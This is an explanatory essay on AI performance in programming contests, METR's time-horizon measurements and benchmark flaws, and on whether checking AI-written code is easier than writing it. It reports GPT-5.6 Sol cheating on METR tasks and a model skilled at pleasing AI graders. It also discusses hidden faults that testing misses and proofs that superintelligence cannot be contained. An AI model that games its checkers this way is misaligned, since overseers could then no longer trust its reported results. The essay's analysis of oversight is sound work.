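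In a heuristic problem, no program can find the best possible answer in the time available, so contestants compete to find a good one. In one problem on AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, each program had to plan 500 steps of upgrades to machines that make apples and machines that build those machines. A common approach is to build a rough plan, then make thousands of random changes, keeping those that help and occasionally accepting a worse plan to avoid getting stuck.

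A contestant who solves every problem in an algorithmic contest can't score any higher, whereas heuristic contests usually leave room for a better score. Both provide a complete task description and automatic scoring, which real software work often lacks.

### From mid-table to first place

OpenAI has the longest record in these contests. The table also includes systems from Google DeepMind, the chip maker Nvidia, and two smaller AI companies, Sakana AI and DeepReinforce. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. The AtCoder finals bring together about a dozen of the best contestants of any age.

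| Date | Contest | AI developer | AI result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IOI | OpenAI | 49th percentile | About half the contestants did better |
| July 2025 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI | Second | One person did better |
| Summer 2025 | IOI | OpenAI | Sixth | Five of 330 contestants did better |
| September 2025 | ICPC finals | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
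| September 2025 | ICPC finals | Google DeepMind | 10 of 12 problems | Best team solved 11 |
| December 2025 | AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | Sakana AI | First | 804 people took part |
| March 2026 | Three Codeforces rounds | DeepReinforce | First in each | Two rounds were for lower-rated contestants |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, heuristic | OpenAI | First | All finalists scored lower |
| July 2026 | AtCoder finals, algorithm | OpenAI | 8,300 points | Runner-up scored 4,300 |
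| August 2026 | IOI | Nvidia | 535.4 of 600 | Best contestant scored 498.27 |

The Decoder reported OpenAI's IOI results in *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The 2024 system was specially trained for coding and used a hand-engineered procedure to produce its answers. OpenAI says it did not train its later systems for particular contests, which makes their results better evidence of general programming skill.

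AI systems' contest ratings also rose quickly. Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, gives contestants Elo-style ratings. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, used simulated Codeforces contests to estimate a rating of 808 for GPT-4o and 1,673 for o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Those ratings put GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 at the 89th. By May 2026, *Solvita* had estimated ratings between 2,700 and 2,850 for three newer models working without extra tools. By Elo's formula, a contestant rated 2,700 would finish ahead of one rated 1,673 more than 99% of the time, but the comparison is rough because the two papers used different contests.

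At the 2025 ICPC finals, teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 according to the official scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), though accounts differ on the number. It solved the last of them two minutes before the end. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems they solve and breaks ties by time. The team's solution times added up to 1,278 minutes, and its ten failed submissions on those problems added 20 minutes each, for a total of 1,478.

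OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. The eight failed submissions would add 160 penalty minutes, but that would not affect the ranking of a team that had solved more problems than any other. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), the system received the problems in the same PDF format as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. Willison (2025) adds that it could run code but had no internet access.

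Google's system solved ten of the twelve problems. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it solved Problem C, which no university team solved, within the first half hour. The official scoreboard shows that the best university team, St. Petersburg, solved every problem except C, so it solved both problems that Google's system missed.

The 2026 ICPC finals have not taken place. One ICPC page still lists them for November 2026 in Dubai, while the ICPC home page gives 4–9 April 2027.

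### The AtCoder finals

OpenAI's model led for most of the ten-hour heuristic final in July 2025, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known online as Psyho, overtook it and won. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) says that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division.

A year later, OpenAI came first in both divisions, even though the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. In the algorithm division, its system quickly solved three of the five problems but struggled with the other two. Borys Minaiev, one of the system's developers, described those two as significantly harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The system took about three hours to solve the fourth problem and solved the fifth later still. Dębiak observed that earlier AI systems either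 found a correct solution quickly or made no progress, and that this one no longer had that limitation. Minaiev said that six months earlier OpenAI's systems could not have solved most of the problems.

OpenAI sponsored the event, but it took place in public, and expert rivals followed the system's progress. The result is probably the best evidence that an AI system can beat top adult contestants in both kinds of contest.

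Sakana AI's win in December 2025 was less clear-cut. According to Sakana AI, its agent made its first submission two hours into the four-hour contest and immediately took first place. It then competed closely with the eventual runner-up, a person who competes as yosupo. The agent did well partly by treating machines that were not yet running as if they already had value, which helped it plan ahead. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it difficult. He thought people were still better at making the initial plan, and that the agent's advantage came from an overwhelming amount of trial and error. Over all its contests, the agent's rating would have placed it only 66th among active contestants.

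DeepReinforce's claims warrant more caution. Li and colleagues report that their system, GrandCode, finished first in three Codeforces rounds in March 2026 and was the first to complete every problem. Only one of those rounds officially included the higher-rated division, and GrandCode finished that round in 1 hour 41 minutes of the two and a half hours allowed. The team entered under ordinary user names, although Mike Mirzayanov, who founded Codeforces, had announced a rule restricting AI in its contests. The organisers therefore did not supervise the runs as they might an official AI entry.

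### Nvidia at the 2026 Olympiad

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a stricter test. Nvidia ran its system during the IOI itself, before the problems were public, so the training data could not have included the problems or their solutions. The contest had two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Nvidia followed the contestants' rules, which banned internet access and allowed up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute.

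Nvidia reports that its system scored 535.4 out of 600, well above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. Global Times (2026) confirms the best human score, 498.27 by Xu Qiwen of China, in a field of nearly 400 contestants. Nvidia's paper claims that no AI system had previously outscored the best contestant on an IOI problem set.

### An early forecast

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's o3 model ranked about 175th in the world at competitive programming and that an internal model was around 50th. He thought OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year.

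Altman's forecast was slightly early, but anyone who dismissed it in early 2025 was further off. In 2025 OpenAI's systems came second at AtCoder and sixth at the IOI, and no public ranking put one of them first among all competitive programmers. Their ICPC result would have won that contest, but the contestants were university students. In April 2026, Li and colleagues still listed the best AI result before their own as eighth place, which a Google model achieved on past problems. If the test is beating the best adults in a live contest, OpenAI passed it in July 2026, about seven months after Altman's date.

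### Many attempts and a lot of hardware

Contests limit time and submissions but not how much computing power a contestant may use between submissions. Nvidia used up to 760 of its GB300 processors at once. In each of the first four rounds of its method, GenCorrect, the model wrote 200 solutions per problem, submitted ten and used the feedback to improve the next batch. In the fifth round it wrote 1,000 solutions. It also wrote programs to generate test inputs, ran its solutions on 100 of those inputs and submitted the ten that ranked highest. A human contestant could also make 50 submissions, but could not write 1,800 programs for each of six problems.

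Repeated attempts make a contestant more likely to solve a problem, just as they make a guard more likely to fail eventually. A model that solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50. The gain is smaller when the model misunderstands the problem in the same way each time, and it depends on having a way to recognise the correct attempt.

OpenAI's 2024 IOI system scored 213 points with the official 50 submissions per problem and 362, just above the gold threshold, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000. On the 2025 IOI problems, a small Nvidia model scored 291 after special training and 468 with GenCorrect, above the gold threshold of 438.3. In an earlier Nvidia paper, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had reached gold level by using large numbers of attempts.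 *Solvita* put its three models into a loop that solves, tests and revises, which raised their estimated ratings above 3,000 without changing the models.

The official judge also helps. Li and colleagues checked GrandCode's own tests on 50 Codeforces problems. Of the solutions that passed the first version of these tests, only 42 also passed the official ones. Better tests raised this to 48, and the last two needed feedback from Codeforces. Outside a contest, a programmer may have no such judge.

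So these contests do not show that a single attempt by a current model beats the best human attempt. According to the Nvidia paper, its comparison is not one of equal resources. But human overseers face the whole system, and a company that can afford thousands of attempts in a contest can afford them elsewhere. This need not be expensive. Sakana AI's agent made 4,773 calls to two commercial models, and its win cost about $1,300.

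### Benchmarks that gave lower scores

Two benchmarks published in 2025 made AI systems look much weaker than the contest headlines did. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which olympiad medallists helped to produce, found that without tools the best model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones at the first attempt. *AetherCode* argued that existing benchmarks were too easy and had poor test cases, and drew its problems from leading contests such as the IOI and ICPC. The best model solved only about a third of them at the first attempt.

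OpenAI's perfect ICPC score came within three months of both papers. The results are compatible because the benchmarks gave publicly available models one try per problem, while the ICPC system combined several models, one of them experimental, and could resubmit. The benchmark results were a good reason not to treat a gold medal as the normal performance of a model that people could use.

That warning has less force now. By September 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro, according to the Nvidia paper. This score is not strictly comparable with the 2025 figures, because the benchmark adds new problems over time and its results depend heavily on their difficulty. AetherCode's original results are a poor guide to what current systems can do, because they are for models more than a year older than those that won in 2026.

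### How large is the lead?

A first-place finish gives little indication of how far ahead the winner was. Elo's formula has the same problem with an unbeaten player. Under the formula, a 100% success rate implies an infinite lead, but a short winning streak is consistent with almost any lead, or with none. A contestant rated 94 points below a rival would win three contests in a row against them about 5% of the time.

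Nvidia's lead at the IOI was about 37 points out of 600. When the company later ran its standard method five times on the same problems, the scores averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest would have put the system just behind Xu. Human scores vary as well, and Xu said his first day had not gone well. The system was probably stronger than the best student on these problems, but the margin was small enough that luck could have changed the order.

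The AtCoder algorithm scores of 8,300 and 4,300 do not mean that OpenAI's system was about twice as skilled, although they look more decisive. Each problem carries its own points, and no human finalist solved the third or fifth. Several people might have tied with the system if the problems had been easier. Its lead might have been wider on harder problems, but the contest could not measure that because the system solved all five.

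Scores higher than the winner's are possible in a heuristic contest, but the points do not measure skill directly. The time people would need to match an AI's score is easier to interpret. Dębiak told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score in the 2026 heuristic final, which had lasted two days. He stressed that this was hard to predict, and it is one expert's guess about one problem. The estimate also has no upper limit, since people who kept working might find the missing idea on the third day or never find it.

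## How far does AI programming skill carry over to real software work?

An AI system that beats the best human contestants in programming competitions doesn't necessarily have the same lead in maintaining software. Unlike a contestant, a programmer who maintains software may start with only a message such as "the monthly report is slow for some customers". They have to find out which customers, how slow is too slow, and whether anyone depends on the part they are about to change.

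Most software work also takes place inside existing code, often hundreds of thousands of lines written by people who have since left. A change can work and still be wrong for the project, for instance because it duplicates existing code. The consequences also take longer to appear. A contest program is finished once the judge accepts it, but a poor design decision can slow a team down for years. Tests can partly replace the judge, but they cover only what someone thought to test. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that goals at work may change along the way and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

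### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

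1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks with much the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as 4 hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates by experts or times from its own quality checks.
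3. METR gives the model tools, adjusts the set-up on a few practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set.
4. Software and people look for reward hacks, in which the model gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Human reviewers then decide whether to rescore those runs.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

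If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 16 hours and β = 1, for example, the model would succeed at 80% of 4-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical post from 2025, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks in METR's data. The program must match payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. The task description is 3,000 words long, and people take an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to METR's data. The task is much longer than a contest problem, but as in a contest, someone else has already worked out what the program must do.

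The contractors were also new to each task. METR likens their times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and expects someone who already knows a project to be faster. A 2-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half the tasks that take an experienced employee 2 hours.

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, but the model's chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Running it again would help only with the remaining third.

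### From minutes to days

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

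METR added the last of these in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The method needs tasks that a model fails, and by then few were left. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had this problem, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that the longest tasks are few and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses.

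The estimates also depend on METR's methods. GPT-5's figure rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and the 214-minute figure predates it.

Even so, errors of this size are small compared with a rise from minutes to many hours. People who know the data well have underestimated the trend. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by early March she had called her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

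The speed of the trend is less certain than its direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's data, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 table gave 89 days since 2024. In a year, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 61 hours if it doubled every 188 days, and to about 275 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

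Part of the earlier growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in this easier range. The later rise from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview falls outside it, so it probably reflects a real and large improvement on this kind of task.

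On 20 November 2026, METR published a bigger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

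### The score depends on the checker

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on the tasks. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when cheating counted as success. A third scoring method gave 71 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same work by the same model. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who wants the task done as intended, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating. The highest figure mostly measures skill at satisfying the checker, and that skill is worrying when people find the model's work hard to check.

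A checker can also be too strict. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives a model the code of an open-source project and one real problem report, and the model has to write a fix. Tests based on the original human fix determine whether it succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such problems that people screened for fairness.

OpenAI helped to create that set and stopped endorsing it in February 2026. It had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem report never mentions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The flawed tests lower models' scores and the earlier exposure raises them, but these errors may not cancel out.

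The 59.4% corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Near the top of the scale, a model could therefore score higher by guessing or remembering what a faulty test required. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement, but withdrew that endorsement too after another audit in July 2026.

Maintainers may also reject code that passes the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. METR likewise found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

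### What a 50% success rate leaves out

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he accepts that Mythos Preview was very good at coding compared with its predecessors. But he argues that reliability is the main problem with current AI, and that a graph of tasks completed half the time does not address it. He also points out that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years.

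The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, a quarter of the 16-hour figure. A METR-style curve through those two points would put its 95% horizon at about 50 minutes and its 99% horizon at about 10 minutes, but these are only extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

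How much the 50% bar matters depends on how much effort it takes to notice a failure. A model that succeeds half the time is very useful where a program can reject its failures, as in the contests. If a person needs an afternoon to find out that the work is wrong, the same model may save no time.

Nathan Witkin goes further than Marcus, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many workers. He cites differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones: METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely limit resources and seldom penalize mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat a horizon as a forecast about jobs. But the best workplace data show a trend corresponding to the graph's rise, which we would not expect if the graph had no bearing on real work.

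### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' real tasks without help. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The other two rows come from fitting METR's curve to them, with tasks in the two ranges treated as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, respectively.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
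| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | About 51 minutes | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Fitted 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

OpenAI's data offer some support to both sides of the argument. The 50% horizon in these data doubled about every five months, close to the trend on METR's benchmark, which suggests that the growth is not just a product of artificial tests. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that horizons were doubling roughly every four months and that, if this continued, AI systems might in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks.

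The 80% horizon barely moved. That estimate is rough because it extends the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, but the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar result from OpenAI's detailed figures. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations of METR's benchmark to newer models are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

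Part of this gap comes from the unit of measurement. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might therefore take an outsider well over 2 hours. Even after allowing for the full tenfold difference, the benchmark extrapolations would still be three or four times too high, so the gap in reliability seems real but considerably smaller than a factor of 33 or 41.

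OpenAI's success rates could also understate progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, a model can get much better without its success rate rising much.

### Do programmers with AI get more done?

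How much AI helps the people who use it has to be measured separately from how often agents succeed unaided. METR ran a randomised trial of this in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

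The trial is good evidence about how the tools of early 2025 affected experts working on familiar code, but a poor guide to current tools. METR began a larger trial later that year and reported in February 2026 that developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

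METR thought these results probably understated the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, presumably the ones where AI helped most. METR decided to change the study's design because the tools' popularity had made them harder to test.

The gap between feeling faster and being faster still shows that surveys alone cannot settle the question. Counting code can mislead in a different way, by overstating how much more software is released and used. In work reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

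Simple arithmetic shows how a large gain in coding can turn into a small gain in releases. If writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times faster while everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

An increase of 180% means k is 2.8, and output then rises by 30% if s is about 36%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would rise by only about 56%, because someone would still have to decide what to build, agree on the design, test it and release it. This is only an illustration, since the 180% is a maximum and some of the extra activity may have been wasted. But it shows that AI could write code far faster than people without making a software team far faster.

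### A job with a ready-made checker

A result from July 2026 was at the other extreme. AI translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The job covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines of code a day, faster than any team could carefully read it.

The job was laborious because of its size, but it was easier to check than most software work. The old version showed what the new one should do, so the developers could run both on the same input and compare the results. Existing tests of Bun's behaviour still applied, because a test that runs a JavaScript program doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, also rejects many common memory errors before the software starts. The work could also be split into pieces, each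 with an original to copy.

That gave the AI something close to a contest judge for half a million lines of code, but an incomplete one. Comparing the two versions reveals differences only on inputs that someone tries, and programmers can switch off some of Rust's checks where they need to. A faithful copy also repeats the original's design mistakes. Nobody had to decide what Bun should do, though, and that decision is the hard part of much ordinary software work.

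### Where AI is ahead, level and behind

AI outperforms human programmers on short algorithmic problems with an exact answer, and on large code translations that start from a working original. It also writes code faster than people on almost every kind of task. On self-contained tasks that would take someone new to the project several hours, the best models probably now do better than many professional programmers, though the models' failures are less predictable.

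People and AI agents are closer to level when the goal is clear but the method is open. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated the break-even budget, above which people achieve more than an AI agent for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each. Two older models made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human costs are very uncertain, and the test did not include the newest models.

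At OpenAI, unaided agents' success rates vary greatly by type of work. The table includes rates for both broad categories and particular tasks.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
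| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

The lowest rates are for building systems that other work depends on. Length may explain part of the difference, since answering a question is usually quicker than building a system. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and that agents still struggle with software quality and with planning experiments.

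AI is furthest behind where someone has to decide what is worth doing or whether the result is good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. AI can also still misunderstand requests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wants. He thinks it is also very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly.

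OpenAI's researchers still consider themselves better than AI at judging code quality and at choosing which ideas to pursue. One was not at all sure this advantage would last.

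## Is checking a program easier than writing it?

A person can oversee the work of an AI system that programs better than they do if checking a program takes much less skill than writing one. If checking takes about as much skill, the system's lead in programming also limits how well that person can oversee its work.

### Answers that are easy to confirm

A person looking for the factors of 2,021 can divide it by each prime number in turn, and will fail 13 times before finding that 43 goes in exactly. Checking the answer, 43 × 47, takes one multiplication. The difference grows with the size of the numbers. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two primes of 1,000 digits each. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible, and much of the internet's encryption depends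 on that difficulty.

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, extends the idea to software. A team may need years to write the code behind a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. That check covers only what a visitor can see, so it can't reveal whether the site stores passwords safely or will fail when ten times as many people use it.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. One such question is "Does 2,021 have a factor between 2 and 100?", and the number 43 is the evidence. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

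For software, NP covers only half of what an overseer wants to know. The question "Does any input make this program crash within a million steps?" is in NP, because anyone given such an input can run the program and watch it crash. But the overseer also wants to know when no such input exists, and nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always prove it.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike expects people to have great difficulty evaluating a whole code base written by a language model, because they are not good at finding subtle bugs. If a second model points out a possible bug, however, a person can judge much more easily whether it is real. This should help a lot with the bugs that the second model reports, but after fixing them, a reviewer still doesn't know whether the code contains others.

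### What testing can miss

Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, each stored in 32 bits, and returns their average. Each number has 2³² possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

Programmers therefore test a sample, which works well for common faults. If a fault affects a share f of the inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

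(1 − f)ⁿ

If a fault affects one pair in a thousand, 5,000 random tests will miss it less than 1% of the time. But a year of testing at a billion tests a second will miss a fault that affects only one pair more than 99.8% of the time. Honest mistakes are rarely that narrow, but a dishonest programmer could create such a fault on purpose.

Tests that people choose by hand have a different weakness, because they can miss mistakes that only some inputs trigger. The obvious way to write the averaging program is to add the two numbers and halve the sum. This gives the right answer for 3 and 5, and for 1,000 and 7,000. But an ordinary 32-bit whole number in the language Java cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The program would return −147,483,648 as the average of 2,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000. The same mistake went unnoticed for about nine years in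 a search routine in Java's standard library.

### No method works for every program

No automatic checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which establishes the same limit for any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the proof, which relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result about the halting problem. Turing showed that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "doubles its input". To find out whether a program X finishes on some input, they could write a new program that first runs X on that input and then doubles its own input. The new program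 doubles its input if X finishes, and otherwise never produces anything. Checking it would therefore reveal whether X finishes, and since no method can do that for every program and input, the perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem applies only to what a program computes, so a checker can still tell whether a program's text contains a loop or a network call. It can also find out whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input by running it. The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. Rust's compiler avoids the problem by rejecting any program that it can't show to follow certain memory rules, so it also rejects some harmless programs.

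In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied Turing's result to AI safety. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would harm people and otherwise lets it act. They then imagine a program that runs another program and harms people once that program finishes. Anyone who could always tell whether the combined program was harmful could also tell whether the first part finishes. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem, because a superintelligence could run any program and would take in information as complex as the state of the world.

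This proof has almost nothing to do with intelligence and applies equally to any general-purpose programming language. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident enough that they are safe. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but the theorem does not settle that. The definition of containment is also so strict that it excludes a guard that blocks every program it could not confirm was harmless. Such a guard would prevent the harm, but it would also block some harmless programs.

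Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no method can check an arbitrary AI model. They argue that developers should instead build models from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned, and require every model to halt after a finite number of steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected such restrictions, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not work within them.

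Melo and colleagues are right about the mathematics, since a result about all programs doesn't rule out a class of programs that people can check. But nobody has built a leading language model out of proven parts, and proving one "aligned" would first require a precise definition of the word. Their reply is much stronger for ordinary software. A reviewer who can't tell whether a program will ever finish can send it back and ask for one that obviously will, without having to solve the halting problem.

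### How a proof covers every input

Formal verification replaces a sample of tests with a proof that covers every input the specification allows. For the averaging program, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Someone writes the specification. If the inputs a and b satisfy 0 ≤ a ≤ b, the program must return their average, rounded down.
2. A tool translates the program into logic, including the limit on the size of a 32-bit number.
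3. A person or an AI system tries to prove that the program meets the specification. The attempt fails for the version that adds the numbers first, because a + b may be too large. The programmer changes it to a + (b − a)/2, in which no value ever exceeds b, and the proof succeeds.
4. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program that applies the rules of logic, confirms every step.

This short proof covers about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs. It relies on the condition 0 ≤ a ≤ b, so any other code that uses the program needs its own proof that it meets this condition.

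The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may access). *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one of seL4's theorems, about an operation that swaps two access permissions. The theorem is that if the kernel's memory contains no dangling pointers (references to things that are no longer there) before the swap, it contains none afterwards. Like many theorems about software, it has the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code C runs, Q is true afterwards.

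The table's figures for the size of the project come from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Its figures for effort come from slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group then worked.

| Part of the project | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 verified |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, not verified |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Design, as a prototype in the language Haskell | 2 person-years |
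| First version in C | 2 weeks, then 2 months of debugging and testing |
| Proof of the kernel | 12 person-years |
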